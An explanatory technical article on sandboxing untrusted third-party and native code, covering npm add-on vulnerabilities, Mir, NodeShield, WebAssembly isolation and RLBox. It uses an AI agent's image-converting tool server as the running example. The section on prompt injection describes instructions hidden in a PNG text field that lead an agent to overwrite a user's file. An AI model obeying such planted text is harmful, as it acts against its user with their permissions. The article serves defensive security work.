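# Runtime sandboxing of third-party tools and native code

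## What an untrusted component can reach

Runtime sandboxing enforces limits on which memory, files, network addresses and system calls a piece of code can use while it runs. It is mainly used for third-party code, which includes libraries, plug-ins and compiled modules from public registries and, more recently, the programs that people connect to AI agents as tools. Such code is treated as an untrusted component because it may contain bugs, be under an attacker's control, or come from someone malicious. A wrapper is narrower than a sandbox and consists of a layer of code around the component that checks calls into or out of it before they go through. Sandboxing is designed on the assumption that some bad code will run despite code review and vulnerability scanning, which are meant to find it beforehand.

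Without a sandbox, a component can usually do everything its host program can do, because of how operating systems assign permissions.

### Why a library has all the rights of its host

A process is a running program together with the resources the operating system has given it. These include an address space, which is the set of memory addresses the program can use. The processor and the kernel (the core of the operating system) keep the address spaces of different processes separate, so a text editor cannot normally read a password manager's memory. A process has one or more threads, which are separate sequences of instructions. Each thread has its own stack and processor registers, but all threads in a process share its address space.

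A process needs the kernel to reach anything outside its own memory. It makes a system call, such as a request to open a file or start a network connection, and the kernel allows or refuses it mainly according to the user account the process runs under. Permissions that a component has merely because the process or user running it has them are called ambient authority. An image converter that Alice starts on an ordinary Linux machine can open her pictures, but it can also open her private login keys, because those files belong to the same account and the kernel has no information about what an image converter needs.

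When a program loads a library, the operating system maps the library's code into the program's address space, and the program calls the library's functions directly. The library runs under the program's user account and shares its memory, so it can read every address that the program can read, and the kernel treats the library's system calls as the program's.

High-level languages limit this a little. A JavaScript module cannot create a pointer to an arbitrary address, because the language has no such operation and its runtime checks the bounds of every array. Those checks do not apply to a native add-on, a compiled module, usually written in C or C++, that a high-level program loads and calls. Christou, Ntousakis and colleagues (2023) studied add-ons for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. In *Hybrid Protection against Native Node.js Add-ons*, they warn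 that one line of memory-unsafe code can compromise an otherwise safe application, and that add-ons can also bypass language-level protections.

### A PNG decoder behind an AI agent

Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop and can call outside functions) to convert a folder of PNG images to another format. The agent calls a function named "convert image" on a tool server, a program that offers functions to agents. This server runs on Node.js, and its author installed a PNG decoder from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The decoder, which the user has probably never heard of, is a thin JavaScript layer over a compiled C++ module.

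Christou and colleagues use a real package, png-img, as their example, with a flaw listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. The package's decoder calculates how much memory it needs by multiplying the image's height by the number of bytes per row. Both are 32-bit integers, so a product of 2³² or more wraps round, leaving only the remainder after division by 2³². If a file declares 65,537 rows of 65,536 bytes, the true product is 4,295,032,832. Subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296) leaves 65,536, so the program reserves room for only one row. As it decodes the other rows, it writes them over whatever lies next in memory.

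One way the decoder can do harm is thus through memory. An attacker who controls what the decoder overwrites can target a stored value that determines which instruction runs next, such as a return address or function pointer, and so take over the process. The attacker usually does this by stringing together fragments of code already in the address space, a technique known as code reuse. A flaw that lets the attacker read memory that should be off limits is enough to leak another user's picture or an access key held by the server. An attack that only crashes the decoder still ends the Node.js process and every request in it.

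The language's own interfaces are a second channel, which requires no memory error. The JavaScript half of the package can load Node's file and network modules, start other programs, read environment variables, which often hold passwords, or replace a function that the rest of the server relies on. npm does not prevent this. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* (2026) describes how installed packages may freely access files, the network and environment variables.

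The component's compiled C++ code can call the operating system directly. If the server's author replaces Node's file module with one that rejects paths outside the picture folder, the C++ code can still bypass that check by making the system call to open a file itself.

An untrusted decoder can also affect its caller through the data it returns. Even without access to files or the network, it returns pixels, dimensions and any text the file contains, and the caller acts on them. It can return an altered picture, or a false width that causes errors in the next library to process the image. PNG files have text fields, and if the tool server passes one back to the agent, the model reads it with the rest of its input. Limits on the decoder's memory and system calls don't restrict what it returns.

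### Buggy components and malicious ones

The decoder can become dangerous in two ways. First, its author may make an honest mistake that an attacker exploits with a crafted image. This attacker initially controls only the input. Second, someone may write the decoder to do harm or slip harmful code into a new version, and that code runs from the start without an exploit.

Much of the research on native add-ons considers only honest developers. Christou and colleagues study memory errors in benign modules and explicitly exclude modules that try to evade their protection. *Bilingual Problems* (Staicu, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that developers are not malicious, though it mentions that native code is a good place to hide a malicious payload.

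A defence built on that assumption may fail against a hostile author. A check that rejects PNG files with absurd dimensions stops the overflow above, but it doesn't stop a decoder that copies Alice's keys whenever it runs. Permissions that a tool infers from the component itself have the same weakness. Christou and colleagues' system, BinWrap, derives the system calls it will allow from the add-on's compiled code. If a benign decoder never opens a network connection, BinWrap allows it no network calls, so an exploit inside it cannot make any. But a hostile author can add code that opens a connection, and BinWrap will find that code and allow the connection unless a human objects.

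An untrusted package can run code before any program loads it. When a developer installs a package, npm automatically runs the installation scripts that the package declares, with the developer's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors*, but a sandbox that starts when a program loads the package is too late to restrict them.

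*Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) describes code in the npm package node-ipc that tried to replace all files with a heart emoji when users in Russia or Belarus ran it. The code was a protest against the war in Ukraine. In November 2025, a self-spreading attack reached 746 packages from 80 maintainers in about 14 hours, according to a security vendor's count in Panther's *A Data Driven Analysis of the Sha1 Hulud 2.0 Campaign*. Those maintainers were victims, so a package's good record is little assurance that its next version will be safe.

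A boundary that contains a malicious component will generally also contain a buggy one that has been hijacked, because an attacker who fully controls a component has about the same power as a malicious author. Such boundaries tend to add more overhead and be harder to work with, so many designs still assume that components are buggy but not malicious.

### What the protection itself rests on

A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks every access against a policy. The code it checks must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it. The careful file module from the example fails both requirements once a native add-on shares its process, because the add-on can bypass the module with a direct system call and overwrite its data in memory. The kernel does much better, since an ordinary process can neither bypass it nor write to its memory. But the kernel's usual policy is too coarse,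 because it sets permissions per user, so a decoder that Alice runs gets the same access as Alice.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" here means that a fault in the base defeats the protection. For BinWrap, the base includes the whole Node.js runtime, the system libraries, the kernel, and the processor feature that separates memory. Moving the boundary outward, for instance by putting the decoder in its own process, can reduce the base, but the kernel stays in the base as long as both processes run on it.

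### How a local tool server starts

Most agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The application that contains the agent, called the host, runs one client for each tool server. The client and server exchange requests and results in JSON, a text format for structured data. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and can access only what the agent sends it. What a local server can access depends on how it is started.

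The Model Context Protocol specification requires the client to launch a local server as a subprocess. The client writes messages to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), forbids the server from writing anything but valid protocol messages to standard output. It also allows the same message format over other channels, such as local sockets.

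These rules govern messages but do not restrict the server's permissions. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentBound* that the specification leaves safety to the host application and its engineers, and that many servers run as local subprocesses with the agent's operating-system privileges and no isolation. A subprocess has its own address space, so an overflow in the PNG decoder cannot directly corrupt the agent's memory. But the decoder runs under the same user account as the agent, so it can open any file the agent can.

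Client libraries can limit what the child process receives. ExMCP, a library for the Elixir language, passes on only a short list of environment variables by default, and programmers must opt in to the older behavior of passing them all. This keeps a password in an environment variable from the decoder, but the decoder can still read a password in a file in Alice's home directory.

The command that launches a server is itself a risk because it runs a program. Some clients offer a one-click set-up that takes this command from a link or a configuration file. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal to amend the standard, describes clients that execute these commands without showing them to the user. An attacker who writes the command can then run code without exploiting a flawed decoder.

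### What prompt injection adds

In an ordinary program, a programmer decides which function runs and where its arguments come from, but in an agent both depend on the model's response to text that may include web pages, e-mails and the output of earlier tool calls. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this text to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

An attacker can then misuse a tool that has no bugs and whose author meant no harm. For example, a text field in one of Alice's downloaded images might instruct the agent to call the converter again with a different output path that overwrites a file she needs. The tool server would carry out the call with Alice's permissions, because it is a well-formed request from the agent it serves.

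Bühler and colleagues' threat model covers injections of this sort that cause a server to use files, the network or other system resources, but not attacks that only distort the language model's reasoning or answer. They concede that access control cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions granted, because of what they call the semantic gap between what a policy can express and what the user wants. For example, a converter with permission to write to the picture folder can replace every picture in it with a blank image.

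### How common native code is

The most thorough count for npm comes from Christou and colleagues, who copied the whole registry. Of 1,508,366 packages, 63,381, or 4.2%, had at least one native dependency. The authors counted a package if it used NAN or Node-API, the two usual interfaces between JavaScript and C++, either itself or through a dependency. More than three quarters of these packages had a single native dependency. (The paper also gives a total of 97,161, which is the sum of two separate tallies and does not square with the 63,381.)

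That count is old. The paper was published in 2023 and gives no date for its copy of the registry, but Staicu and colleagues put npm at 1.5 million packages in February 2021, so the copy is probably from about then. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) reports over 3.5 million packages by July 2025. There seems to be no newer count of native dependencies across all of npm.

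Newer figures for related software are much higher. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100,000 most downloaded Python packages as of January 2026. Only 8,152 contained native extensions, Python's term for native add-ons, but 58.9% of the 100,000 depended on at least one of those packages, directly or through others. *Cross-Language Dependency Analysis for VS Code Extension Ecosystem* (Brunnegård and Carlstedt, 2025) studied extensions for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, and found that 455 of 3,078 (14.7%) had native code in the extension itself or in its dependencies. These percentages measure slightly different things. The npm figure covers every package in the registry, including the many that hardly anyone uses, and probably understates how often a working application has native code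 in its process.

### How native extensions fail in practice

Staicu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when scripting languages interact with C or C++ code. They first wrote small, deliberately careless extensions for Node.js, Python and Ruby and passed them awkward values to find out which mistakes each language's interface would catch.

| Mistake in the extension | Node.js | Python | Ruby |
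|---|---|---|---|
| No check on an argument's type | Extension's author must check | Stops with an exception | Stops with an exception |
| Text containing a null character, which ends a string in C | Passes through | Refuses | Refuses |
| Number too large for the C type | Passes through | Refuses | Refuses |
| Returning memory that nobody has initialised | Possible with Node-API; NAN seems to clear it | Possible | Seems to clear it |
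| Crash in the native code | Ends the process | Ends the process | Ends the process |

Node.js was the most permissive of the three. Its maintainers blamed the packages that misuse the interface rather than the interface itself, but promised to fix some of the behaviour, including number overflow. Package authors can add the missing checks, but the other two languages show that the interface could make many of them unnecessary.

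The team then looked for the same mistakes in published code. They selected packages from the npm registry of 9 February 2021 that depend directly on one of five helper packages for native development, then discarded those without C or C++, which left 6,432. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to trace arguments from where they enter the C++ function to where the function converts them to a C++ type. The analysis raised a warning if there was no type check along the way. Another version joined the data-flow graphs of the C++ function and the JavaScript function that calls it, so that a check in either one would count.

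Manual checks confirmed the warnings and led to working exploits against 33 packages, including the database module sqlite3, which has about 450,000 downloads a week. The exploits cause crashes, memory leaks or reads of uninitialised memory. In one string-search package, passing a number instead of a string made the code reuse the string from the previous call, so an attacker could test guesses at another user's password. The count of 33 is best read as a minimum, because most of the packages the analysis flagged could not be installed and crashes were the main form of proof.

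Those exploits assume an attacker who can pass the package any arguments that JSON can represent. Staicu and colleagues also considered a weaker attacker, who can only send web requests to an application that uses the package. Among 1,993 public projects that depend on seven of the vulnerable packages, they found six web applications open to such an attack. In one, a request with a small object instead of text in its image field brought down the server, although the programmer had followed the standard advice against database injection. The work led to seven entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, six of them rated high in severity.

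Vulnerable native code can do worse than crash a program. *CHARON* (2025), a later analysis of about 11,800 npm and Python packages with native code, tracks data across multiple functions and in both directions across the language boundary. It found 5,813 vulnerable data flows in 116 packages, all confirmed by hand. In one demonstration, a buffer overflow in a native extension led to arbitrary code execution.

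One maintainer dismissed a bug report from Staicu and colleagues, arguing that an attacker was unlikely to trigger the bug remotely. That depends on what software passes input to the package. An MCP server receives its arguments as JSON, which the stronger attacker in the study can also supply. If the server passes those arguments to a native add-on unchecked, anyone who can influence the model's tool calls can supply the same kind of input as that attacker.

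## Language-level wrappers that check what a module uses

JavaScript code can affect the outside world only through objects that the runtime or other modules give it. For example, the JavaScript half of the PNG package needs Node's file module to open a file and the global `process` object to read a password from an environment variable. A language-level wrapper replaces such objects with guarded copies before the module runs. The module still uses the same names, but each use must pass a check.

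In *Applying Dynamic Coarse-Grained Library Interposition to Security*, Ntousakis (2024) calls the general technique dynamic interposition, which means inserting new code at a program's existing interfaces. Node.js makes this fairly easy because it loads each module as text while the program runs, so a tool can rewrite the text, or change what its names refer to, just before the module starts. Ntousakis puts the overhead of working only at the borders between modules below 5%, whereas tools that follow every instruction or procedure usually slow a program down a lot.

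### How a module receives guarded objects

*Preventing Dynamic Library Compromise on Node.js via RWX-Based Privilege Reduction* (Vasilakis, Staicu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, called Mir. The paper's example is a benign library that turns text into objects by passing it to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. Anyone who controls the text can make the library load the file and network modules and send files to another machine. But the library's own source uses little more than `eval` and a logging module, so Mir can block the rest without breaking the library.

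Mir has to start before any other library. It then does the following:

1. It replaces `require`, the function through which Node.js modules import one another, so that every import goes through Mir.
2. For each module, it builds a fresh table of the names that the module can use without defining them, such as `process`, `eval` and `Array`, and wraps each value in a check.
3. It encloses the module's source in a function that begins by declaring local variables with those names and giving them the guarded values. JavaScript looks for a name in the nearest scope first, so the module finds the guarded `process` instead of the original.
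4. Once the module has loaded, Mir wraps the functions and values it exports, so that the importing code can use only the ones it has permission for.

For a logging function named `info`, a simplified guard looks like this:

```
const guardedLog = {
  info: (...args) => {
    if (!permitted("log.info", "X")) throw new AccessControlException();
    return log.info(...args);
  }
};
```

Each module gets its own set of guards, because two modules may need different things from the same library.

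### Mir's four permissions and the PNG module

A Mir permission list pairs each name with up to four permissions. Read (R) lets a module read a value, copy it and pass it on. Write (W) lets it change or delete the value. Execute (X) lets it call a function or use it to construct an object. Import (I) lets it load one particular library. Mir needs the import permission because a module that may call `require` could otherwise load anything. Mir ties this permission to the library's full path on disk because the same package name can refer to different versions in different folders.

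Names not on the list get no permissions. Each step of a dotted name needs its own entry, so a module that reads `process.env` needs R on `process` and on `env`.

Christou and colleagues ran Mir's analysis on `index.js`, the JavaScript file of png-img. The file loads the compiled module, stores that module's `PngImg` function in a variable, and exports a class that hands the raw image to it. The analysis produced five entries:

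| Name | Permissions | What the file does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `module` | R | Reads it to reach its `exports` field |
| `module.exports` | W | Assigns the new class to it |
| `require` | R, X | Calls it to load the compiled module |
| `require('./build/Release/png_img')` | I, R | Loads the compiled module and reads a field from it |
| `require('./build/Release/png_img').PngImg` | R, X | Stores the function and later constructs an image with it |

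`process`, `eval`, the file module and the network modules are missing. If this file tried to use any of them, the guard would throw an exception.

### How static analysis produces the list

Mir gets most of the list by analyzing the module's source. It goes through each function statement by statement, recording the permissions found so far and which outside object each variable stands for. An assignment to an outside name adds W, a call adds X, and other uses add R. Where the code branches, the analysis follows both branches and combines the results.

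In `index.js`, the first statement reads `PngImg` from the compiled module and stores it in the variable `PngImgImpl`. The analysis adds R and records what the variable refers to. Further down, the class constructor contains `new PngImgImpl(rawImg)`. The constructor does not define `PngImgImpl`, so the analysis searches the surrounding scopes, finds the earlier definition, and adds X to the compiled module's `PngImg`. Vasilakis and colleagues ran the analysis on 1,036 packages, taking about 2.5 seconds per package.

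The analysis fails when code builds names at run time. If a module joins `"ba"` and `"r"` and writes to the field with that name, the analysis does not identify the field as `bar`, so it leaves out the W permission. It also cannot follow an imported object that the module passes to another function, because it examines each function separately. These gaps make Mir too strict, so at run time the guard blocks accesses that a benign module needs.

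Some libraries build names this way for a whole interface. The package fs-promise loops over every function in Node's file module to make a new version of each. Mir therefore also loads each library once in advance, without calling its functions, and records what the library accesses while loading. In tests on 81 libraries, static analysis alone allowed the necessary access at 70.59% of 3,431 places in the code, and adding the loading step raised this to 99.09%. Mir still wrongly blocked at least one access in eight libraries, mostly because of how npm runs tests. A developer can fix these cases by adding entries by hand, including wildcards that cover all fields of an object.

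The loading step is safe only with benign libraries. Loading a malicious module runs its code, and Mir would add whatever that code accessed to the list of permitted names.

### What Mir stops

To test Mir against attacks, Vasilakis and colleagues started from 132 publicly known npm vulnerabilities that allowed code execution or escape from a sandbox. They removed those that were misclassified or concerned other platforms and those they could not install or exploit, which left 63. Mir blocked 61 of the attacks. Its runtime crashed on the other two packages even without an attack. On the test suites of the 81 libraries, Mir added an average of 3.3 milliseconds, or 1.93%, to the running time.

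An earlier preprint, *Mir* (Vasilakis, Staicu and colleagues, 2020), describes a harsher test on a library that only passed its input to `eval`. The team wrote over 800 attacks that tried, among other things, to read files, start programs and change global variables. Mir had inferred only two permissions for this library, and the attacks could do nothing beyond arithmetic and simple text operations.

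The 2021 paper also measures how many permissions Mir takes away. It divides the number of permissions a library has by default by the number that Mir leaves it:

PR = |P_base| / |P_S|

The average over the 81 libraries was 143. This number is hard to interpret because permission to print a message counts as much as permission to write a file. In a more informative manual inspection, the authors found that only one of the libraries kept access to the functions they considered critical for the whole system, such as those that start programs or read and write files.

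Mir checks which function a module calls, but not the arguments. If a library normally runs shell commands, an attacker who can insert a command into its input gets past Mir. The paper's threat model excludes such attacks. It also excludes malicious libraries, whose authors can influence the inferred permissions just as they can with BinWrap.

### NodeShield and malicious packages

*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) assumes a stronger attacker, who controls any number of the packages an application depends on. It assumes that Node.js itself, the package manager and registry, and the tool that lists the application's packages can be trusted. The attacker succeeds by stealing or altering data with abilities that the controlled packages were not given. The paper excludes attacks that only make the application unavailable.

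NodeShield uses two lists. The software bill of materials (SBOM) records which packages an application contains and which of them each package depends on. The capability bill of materials (CBOM), which Cornelissen and Balliu propose as an extension, gives each package up to seven capabilities:

| Capability | What it allows |
|---|---|
| addon | Loading native code |
| code | Running text as code, for instance with `eval` |
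| command | Starting other programs |
| crypto | Using cryptographic functions |
| file-system | Using files |
| network | Using the network |
| system | Reading environment variables and other system information |

NodeShield's capabilities are much coarser than Mir's permissions, but a person can review them. NodeShield puts each file's source into a string and runs it in a separate context, using a built-in Node.js module. The context contains only the global objects that the package's capabilities allow, and NodeShield checks every import against both lists.

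Checking against either list would have stopped a malicious version of the package rate-map, which secretly loaded another package, dl-tar, and used the file module to change dl-tar's code. The SBOM did not list dl-tar as a dependency of rate-map, and the previous version of rate-map had no file-system capability.

In tests on 67 malware samples, NodeShield could stop 66. Some of these were new malicious packages that it stopped only when they were given fewer capabilities than the analysis had inferred from their code. In practice, a developer would have to notice and refuse the extra capabilities. NodeShield works best on malicious updates, where the previous version's capabilities provide a baseline. The sample it missed was node-ipc, the package that overwrote files as a protest. Its earlier, harmless version already used files and the network, so the attack needed no new capabilities.

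NodeShield's prototype infers capabilities by searching the source for patterns such as the names of built-in modules. Malware authors often disguise those names, which can make the search miss capabilities that NodeShield then blocks when the code tries to use them. In 2018, attackers added a disguised package, flatmap-stream, to the dependencies of a tool used to build the Copay cryptocurrency wallet. NodeShield's search found only the system capability in it, so NodeShield blocked the package when it tried to use cryptography, files and the network. Without the disguise, those capabilities would have appeared in the list, and a reviewer could have asked why a package for listing processes suddenly needed the network.

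A package can also use a capability it lacks by calling a dependency that has it. NodeShield does not prevent this at run time, but it shows the reviewer each package's own capabilities together with those of everything it depends on.

### The cost of NodeShield and attempts to escape it

Cornelissen and Balliu estimated the work of reviewing capabilities by examining up to 1,000 recent commits in each of six server projects. On average, a commit that changed dependencies brought between 0 and 0.67 capabilities to review for packages already in use, and between 0.67 and 12.81 when newly added packages were included. Most of the work therefore comes when a project adopts a package, and a large existing application would need a big review at the start.

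NodeShield added less than 1 millisecond to response time on all six server frameworks tested. The paper reports a loss of throughput of up to 360 requests per second, but its measurements for Express show a drop of 380, from 3,210 to 2,830. Memory use rose by 43% to 251%. Short programs slow down more than servers because NodeShield does most of its work at start-up. One command-line program, sails, took 1,367 milliseconds instead of 256. Three of the 86 packages and applications in the evaluation did not work with NodeShield.

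Hostile code may also attack the checks. NodeShield decides whether to allow an import by searching a list with JavaScript's `includes` function, which a malicious package could replace with one that always returns true. NodeShield prevents this by saving a reference to the original function before any package runs. It also keeps sensitive objects in local variables and deletes them from the global scope, so that code which breaks out of its context can't find them there.

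Cornelissen and Balliu tested these defences with published tricks for escaping JavaScript sandboxes. They report 27 tricks in the text and 29 in the results table. Only two worked, and both altered objects that all packages share, which the threat model allows. This is still a gap, because a package with no capabilities could alter a shared object to influence a package that has them. LavaMoat, an industry tool, does protect shared objects, but packages must then keep to a subset of JavaScript.

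### Permissions for the whole runtime

Deno, another JavaScript runtime, has built-in permissions for files and the network, and Node.js now has similar ones. Cornelissen and Balliu point out that neither system distinguishes between an application's dependencies. If the tool server needs network access to fetch pictures, its PNG decoder gets that access too.

Starting a Node.js program with the `--permission` flag restricts what it can use. The documentation for version 26 lists restrictions on the file module, the network, child processes, worker threads, native add-ons, WASI (an interface between WebAssembly programs and the system), direct calls to compiled libraries, and the debugging inspector. Further flags allow these individually. In a trial mode, the program runs as normal so that developers can find out which permissions it needs. The documentation for version 24 does not list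 the network or direct calls to compiled libraries among the restrictions.

Node.js's permission model has been stable since versions 23.5.0 and 22.13.0, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify. Another Mintlify page describes the model as a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from doing accidental damage and warns that malicious code can bypass it. Node's security policy treats all the code it runs as trusted, so a problem that requires a malicious module does not count as a vulnerability.

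*--allow-addons*, a page from nodejs.cn's translated copy of the manual, explains that under `--permission`, Node.js throws an error when a program tries to load an add-on unless the user also passes the `--allow-addons` flag. The tool server cannot run its PNG decoder without that flag. However, the flag lets every package in the process load add-ons, and Node's file restrictions do not apply to their compiled code.

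### Java's Security Manager

Java had permission checks inside its runtime for almost three decades. The Security Manager came with the first version in 1996, mainly so that browsers could run applets, small programs downloaded from web pages, without giving them access to the user's files. Before a library method opened a file or a connection, it called the Security Manager, which could block the operation. Later versions could grant different permissions to code from different sources. They checked the whole chain of calls behind a request and normally refused it if any code in the chain lacked the permission.

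Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in 2025. JEP 411, the proposal to deprecate it, explains that it had long stopped being the main protection for programs on users' machines and that few people had ever used it on servers. The proposal describes the permissions as brittle, the programming as difficult and the checks as slow. Maintaining the checks throughout Java's libraries also took a lot of work for a feature with few users.

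Mir and NodeShield address some of these complaints. Both infer permissions automatically, and NodeShield's lists are short. Both had low runtime overhead in their own evaluations, but neither evaluation covers years of use by ordinary development teams, which is where the Security Manager failed.

### Why compiled code is out of reach

Vasilakis and colleagues exclude native add-ons from Mir for two reasons. Mir's static analysis reads JavaScript source, so it cannot analyse compiled C++. Its guards also depend on JavaScript's memory safety, which C++ lacks, so an add-on could overwrite the guards and the permission list.

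The last entry in the list for `index.js` allows that file to call the compiled `PngImg` function. Mir can check that call, but not the system calls that the C++ code then makes. The overflow in png-img happens entirely inside this permitted call.

NodeShield has the same limit. Its addon capability controls whether a package may load native code, and Cornelissen and Balliu included it because such code can bypass all the other checks. Denying the capability prevents this, but then the PNG decoder does not work. Christou and colleagues therefore use Mir only for the JavaScript half of an add-on and restrict the memory and system calls of the compiled half separately.

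## Confining memory accesses with software fault isolation and WebAssembly

Software fault isolation (SFI) confines compiled code by having a compiler or rewriting tool add a few instructions before memory accesses and jumps so that they stay inside an assigned region of memory. With SFI, the PNG decoder remains in the Node.js process and its JavaScript half can still call it, but an overflow in the decoder can only damage memory in the decoder's own region.

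### Masking an address

Suppose the region is 2^k bytes long and starts at an address B that is a multiple of 2^k. Before the component uses an address a, the added instructions replace it with

a′ = B + (a mod 2^k)

The remainder lies between 0 and 2^k − 1, so a′ lies between B and B + 2^k − 1 whatever a was. An address already in the region has the form B + r, with r smaller than 2^k. Since B is a multiple of 2^k, the remainder is r and a′ equals a, so correct code behaves as before.

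The remainder is the lowest k bits of a, so the processor does not need to divide. One instruction clears the high bits of a, and another sets them to those of B, whose lowest k bits are all zero.

For a 4 GiB region at B = 0x200000000, k is 32, so the mask keeps the lowest 32 bits of an address, which are its last eight hexadecimal digits. If the decoder tries to write to 0x512345678, the mask keeps 0x12345678, and adding B gives 0x212345678. The write lands inside the decoder's region, where it may well corrupt the decoder's own data, and masking does not report the error.

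An access can also cover several bytes, so one that starts at the region's last byte would run past the end. Leaving inaccessible memory on either side of the region prevents this.

Robert Wahbe and three colleagues introduced software fault isolation (SFI) in 1993. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) describes their scheme as adding checks to writes and jumps that a tool could not prove safe. These checks protect the host's data from damage, but a hijacked decoder could still read an access key elsewhere in the process. Preventing such leaks requires masking the addresses of reads too.

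### Why jumps need control as well

An attacker who overwrites a return address could bypass a mask by making the decoder jump straight to the write instruction that follows it. On x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length, a jump can also land in the middle of an instruction. The processor then reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, possibly a system call that the compiler did not generate.

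Wahbe and his colleagues gave each component separate code and data regions, and confined jumps to the code region. McCamant and Morrisett later handled x86's variable-length instructions by dividing the code into aligned chunks of fixed size. No instruction crosses a chunk boundary, and each mask sits in the same chunk as the access it protects. With 32-byte chunks, clearing the lowest five bits of every computed jump target forces the jump to the start of a chunk, so it cannot skip a mask.

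Google built on this idea for Native Client (NaCl), which ran compiled x86 code from websites inside the browser. NaCl's 64-bit version masked addresses, while its 32-bit version used segmentation, a hardware feature, to stop the program if it tried to access an address outside its permitted memory. A separate verifier checked the finished machine code, so users did not have to trust the compiler that added the masks.

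Google has since discontinued NaCl. In *Gobi*, Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2019) use it as an example of how SFI tools stop being viable without committed support. They point out that such a system needs its own compiler backend, linker, loader and base library, and that somebody has to maintain them all. Google's last NaCl patches for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, were for a version released in late 2015. Projects that relied on NaCl had to stay on old compilers or find a replacement.

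### WebAssembly's 8 GiB reservation

WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable low-level code format, replaced NaCl in browsers. A Wasm program can access only its own memory and call only the functions it is given. One compiler translates C or C++ into Wasm, and another translates the Wasm into machine code for a particular processor. All major browsers support Wasm, so people who use it for SFI don't have to maintain most of the tools themselves.

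A Wasm program, or module, keeps its data in a block called linear memory. Its pointers are offsets from the start of this block, and Wasm has no instruction for reading an arbitrary address in the process.

In the common 32-bit form, each memory access adds an index i, which the program computes, to an offset o, which is fixed in the instruction. Both are at most 2³² − 1, so

i + o ≤ 2 × (2³² − 1) = 8,589,934,590

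In 32-bit WebAssembly, a memory access adds a 32-bit index to a 32-bit offset, so the sum is at most two less than 8 GiB. A runtime on a 64-bit machine can therefore reserve an 8 GiB block of addresses for the module and fill everything beyond the module's actual memory with inaccessible guard pages. The machine code adds the block's base address to the sum and accesses memory without checking a limit. If the sum is too large, the access hits a guard page, the processor raises a fault, and the runtime stops the module. Masking would instead redirect the access to a wrong but permitted address.

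Reserving addresses uses hardly any physical memory. An ordinary process on 64-bit x86 Linux has 128 TiB of addresses, enough for at most 16,384 such reservations. A module with 64-bit indexes could refer to addresses far beyond any possible reservation, so its runtime has to check bounds explicitly. *Cage* (2024) replaces these checks with memory tagging, a feature of some Arm processors that labels pointers and pieces of memory and raises a fault when a pointer's label differs from that of the memory it accesses.

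Wasm also restricts jumps. A function can branch only to places within itself, and it calls other functions by number. When a program computes which function to call, the runtime looks the number up in a table and checks that the function has the expected type. Return addresses are outside linear memory, so the overflow in png-img cannot reach them. It can still overwrite the decoder's data, including a stored function number, which can make the decoder call the wrong function. The attacker may then control what the decoder does, but only within the module.

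### No input or output by default

A Wasm module has no instruction for making a system call. It can only call its own functions and those the host supplies. If the tool server gives its PNG decoder only a function for reporting errors, the decoder cannot open Alice's login keys or connect to the network. This holds even if the decoder's author is malicious, provided the Wasm compiler and runtime are correct.

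Many libraries need some access to the system. Gobi, a prototype that uses Wasm to isolate ordinary C libraries, required replacements for several system calls, and each new library needed functions that were still missing. Each replacement could also give code a way to escape the sandbox. For example, if the host supplies a function that can open any path, the library regains the ambient authority that Wasm had removed.

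Gobi translated each library to Wasm and then used wasm2c to turn the Wasm back into C, which an ordinary compiler could process. Gobi's developers isolated the JPEG, PNG and compression libraries in Firefox this way, and the browser drew the same pages as before. But a small program that decoded and re-encoded JPEG images took 85% longer. They attributed most of the slowdown to immature tools and cited the Wasm community's informal target of about 20%.

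### The values that come back

Memory isolation keeps the decoder from accessing the host's memory, but the host still uses what the decoder returns. A host written to trust the decoder may use a returned length as an array index or follow a returned pointer without checking them. A hijacked decoder can then choose a length or pointer that makes the host corrupt its own memory.

Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe many such mistakes in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*. Firefox's renderer, the part that processes web pages, already ran in a process with limited access to the operating system. But an attacker who took over the renderer through a flawed media file could still read and send the user's webmail, so the team isolated the media libraries from the rest of the renderer. They overlooked several kinds of attack at first, and found many of the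 bugs only after building a framework called RLBox to detect them.

While decoding a JPEG, for example, the library can use a callback, a host function that it may call, to pass Firefox the number of input bytes to skip. If Firefox does not check the number, a hijacked library can move Firefox's position in the input outside the buffer. Firefox also used to store pointers to its own objects in the library's data, which would let an attacker learn where Firefox's code is in memory.

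### How tainted types work

RLBox uses the C++ type system to find the places that need a check. Every value that comes out of the sandbox has a type such as `tainted<int>` instead of `int`. The two look the same in memory, but the compiler refuses to use a tainted number where the program expects an ordinary one. A simplified call to a PNG decoder might look like this:

```
auto height = sandbox_invoke(sandbox, png_get_height, image);

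if (height > 0) { ... }      // compiler error: height is tainted

unsigned rows = height.verify([](unsigned h) {
  return h <= MAX_ROWS ? h : 0;
});
```

The function inside `verify` is a validator. The programmer has to write it, because RLBox cannot determine which heights make sense. Until the validator has checked the tainted value, the program can do arithmetic with it, but the result is also tainted, and the program cannot branch on it.

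RLBox handles most pointer work automatically. It checks that every tainted pointer points into sandbox memory and translates between Firefox's 64-bit pointers and Wasm's 32-bit ones, including those in nested structures. The compiler rejects code that passes one of Firefox's own pointers to the library. Programmers must register each callback and can unregister it when the library no longer needs it.

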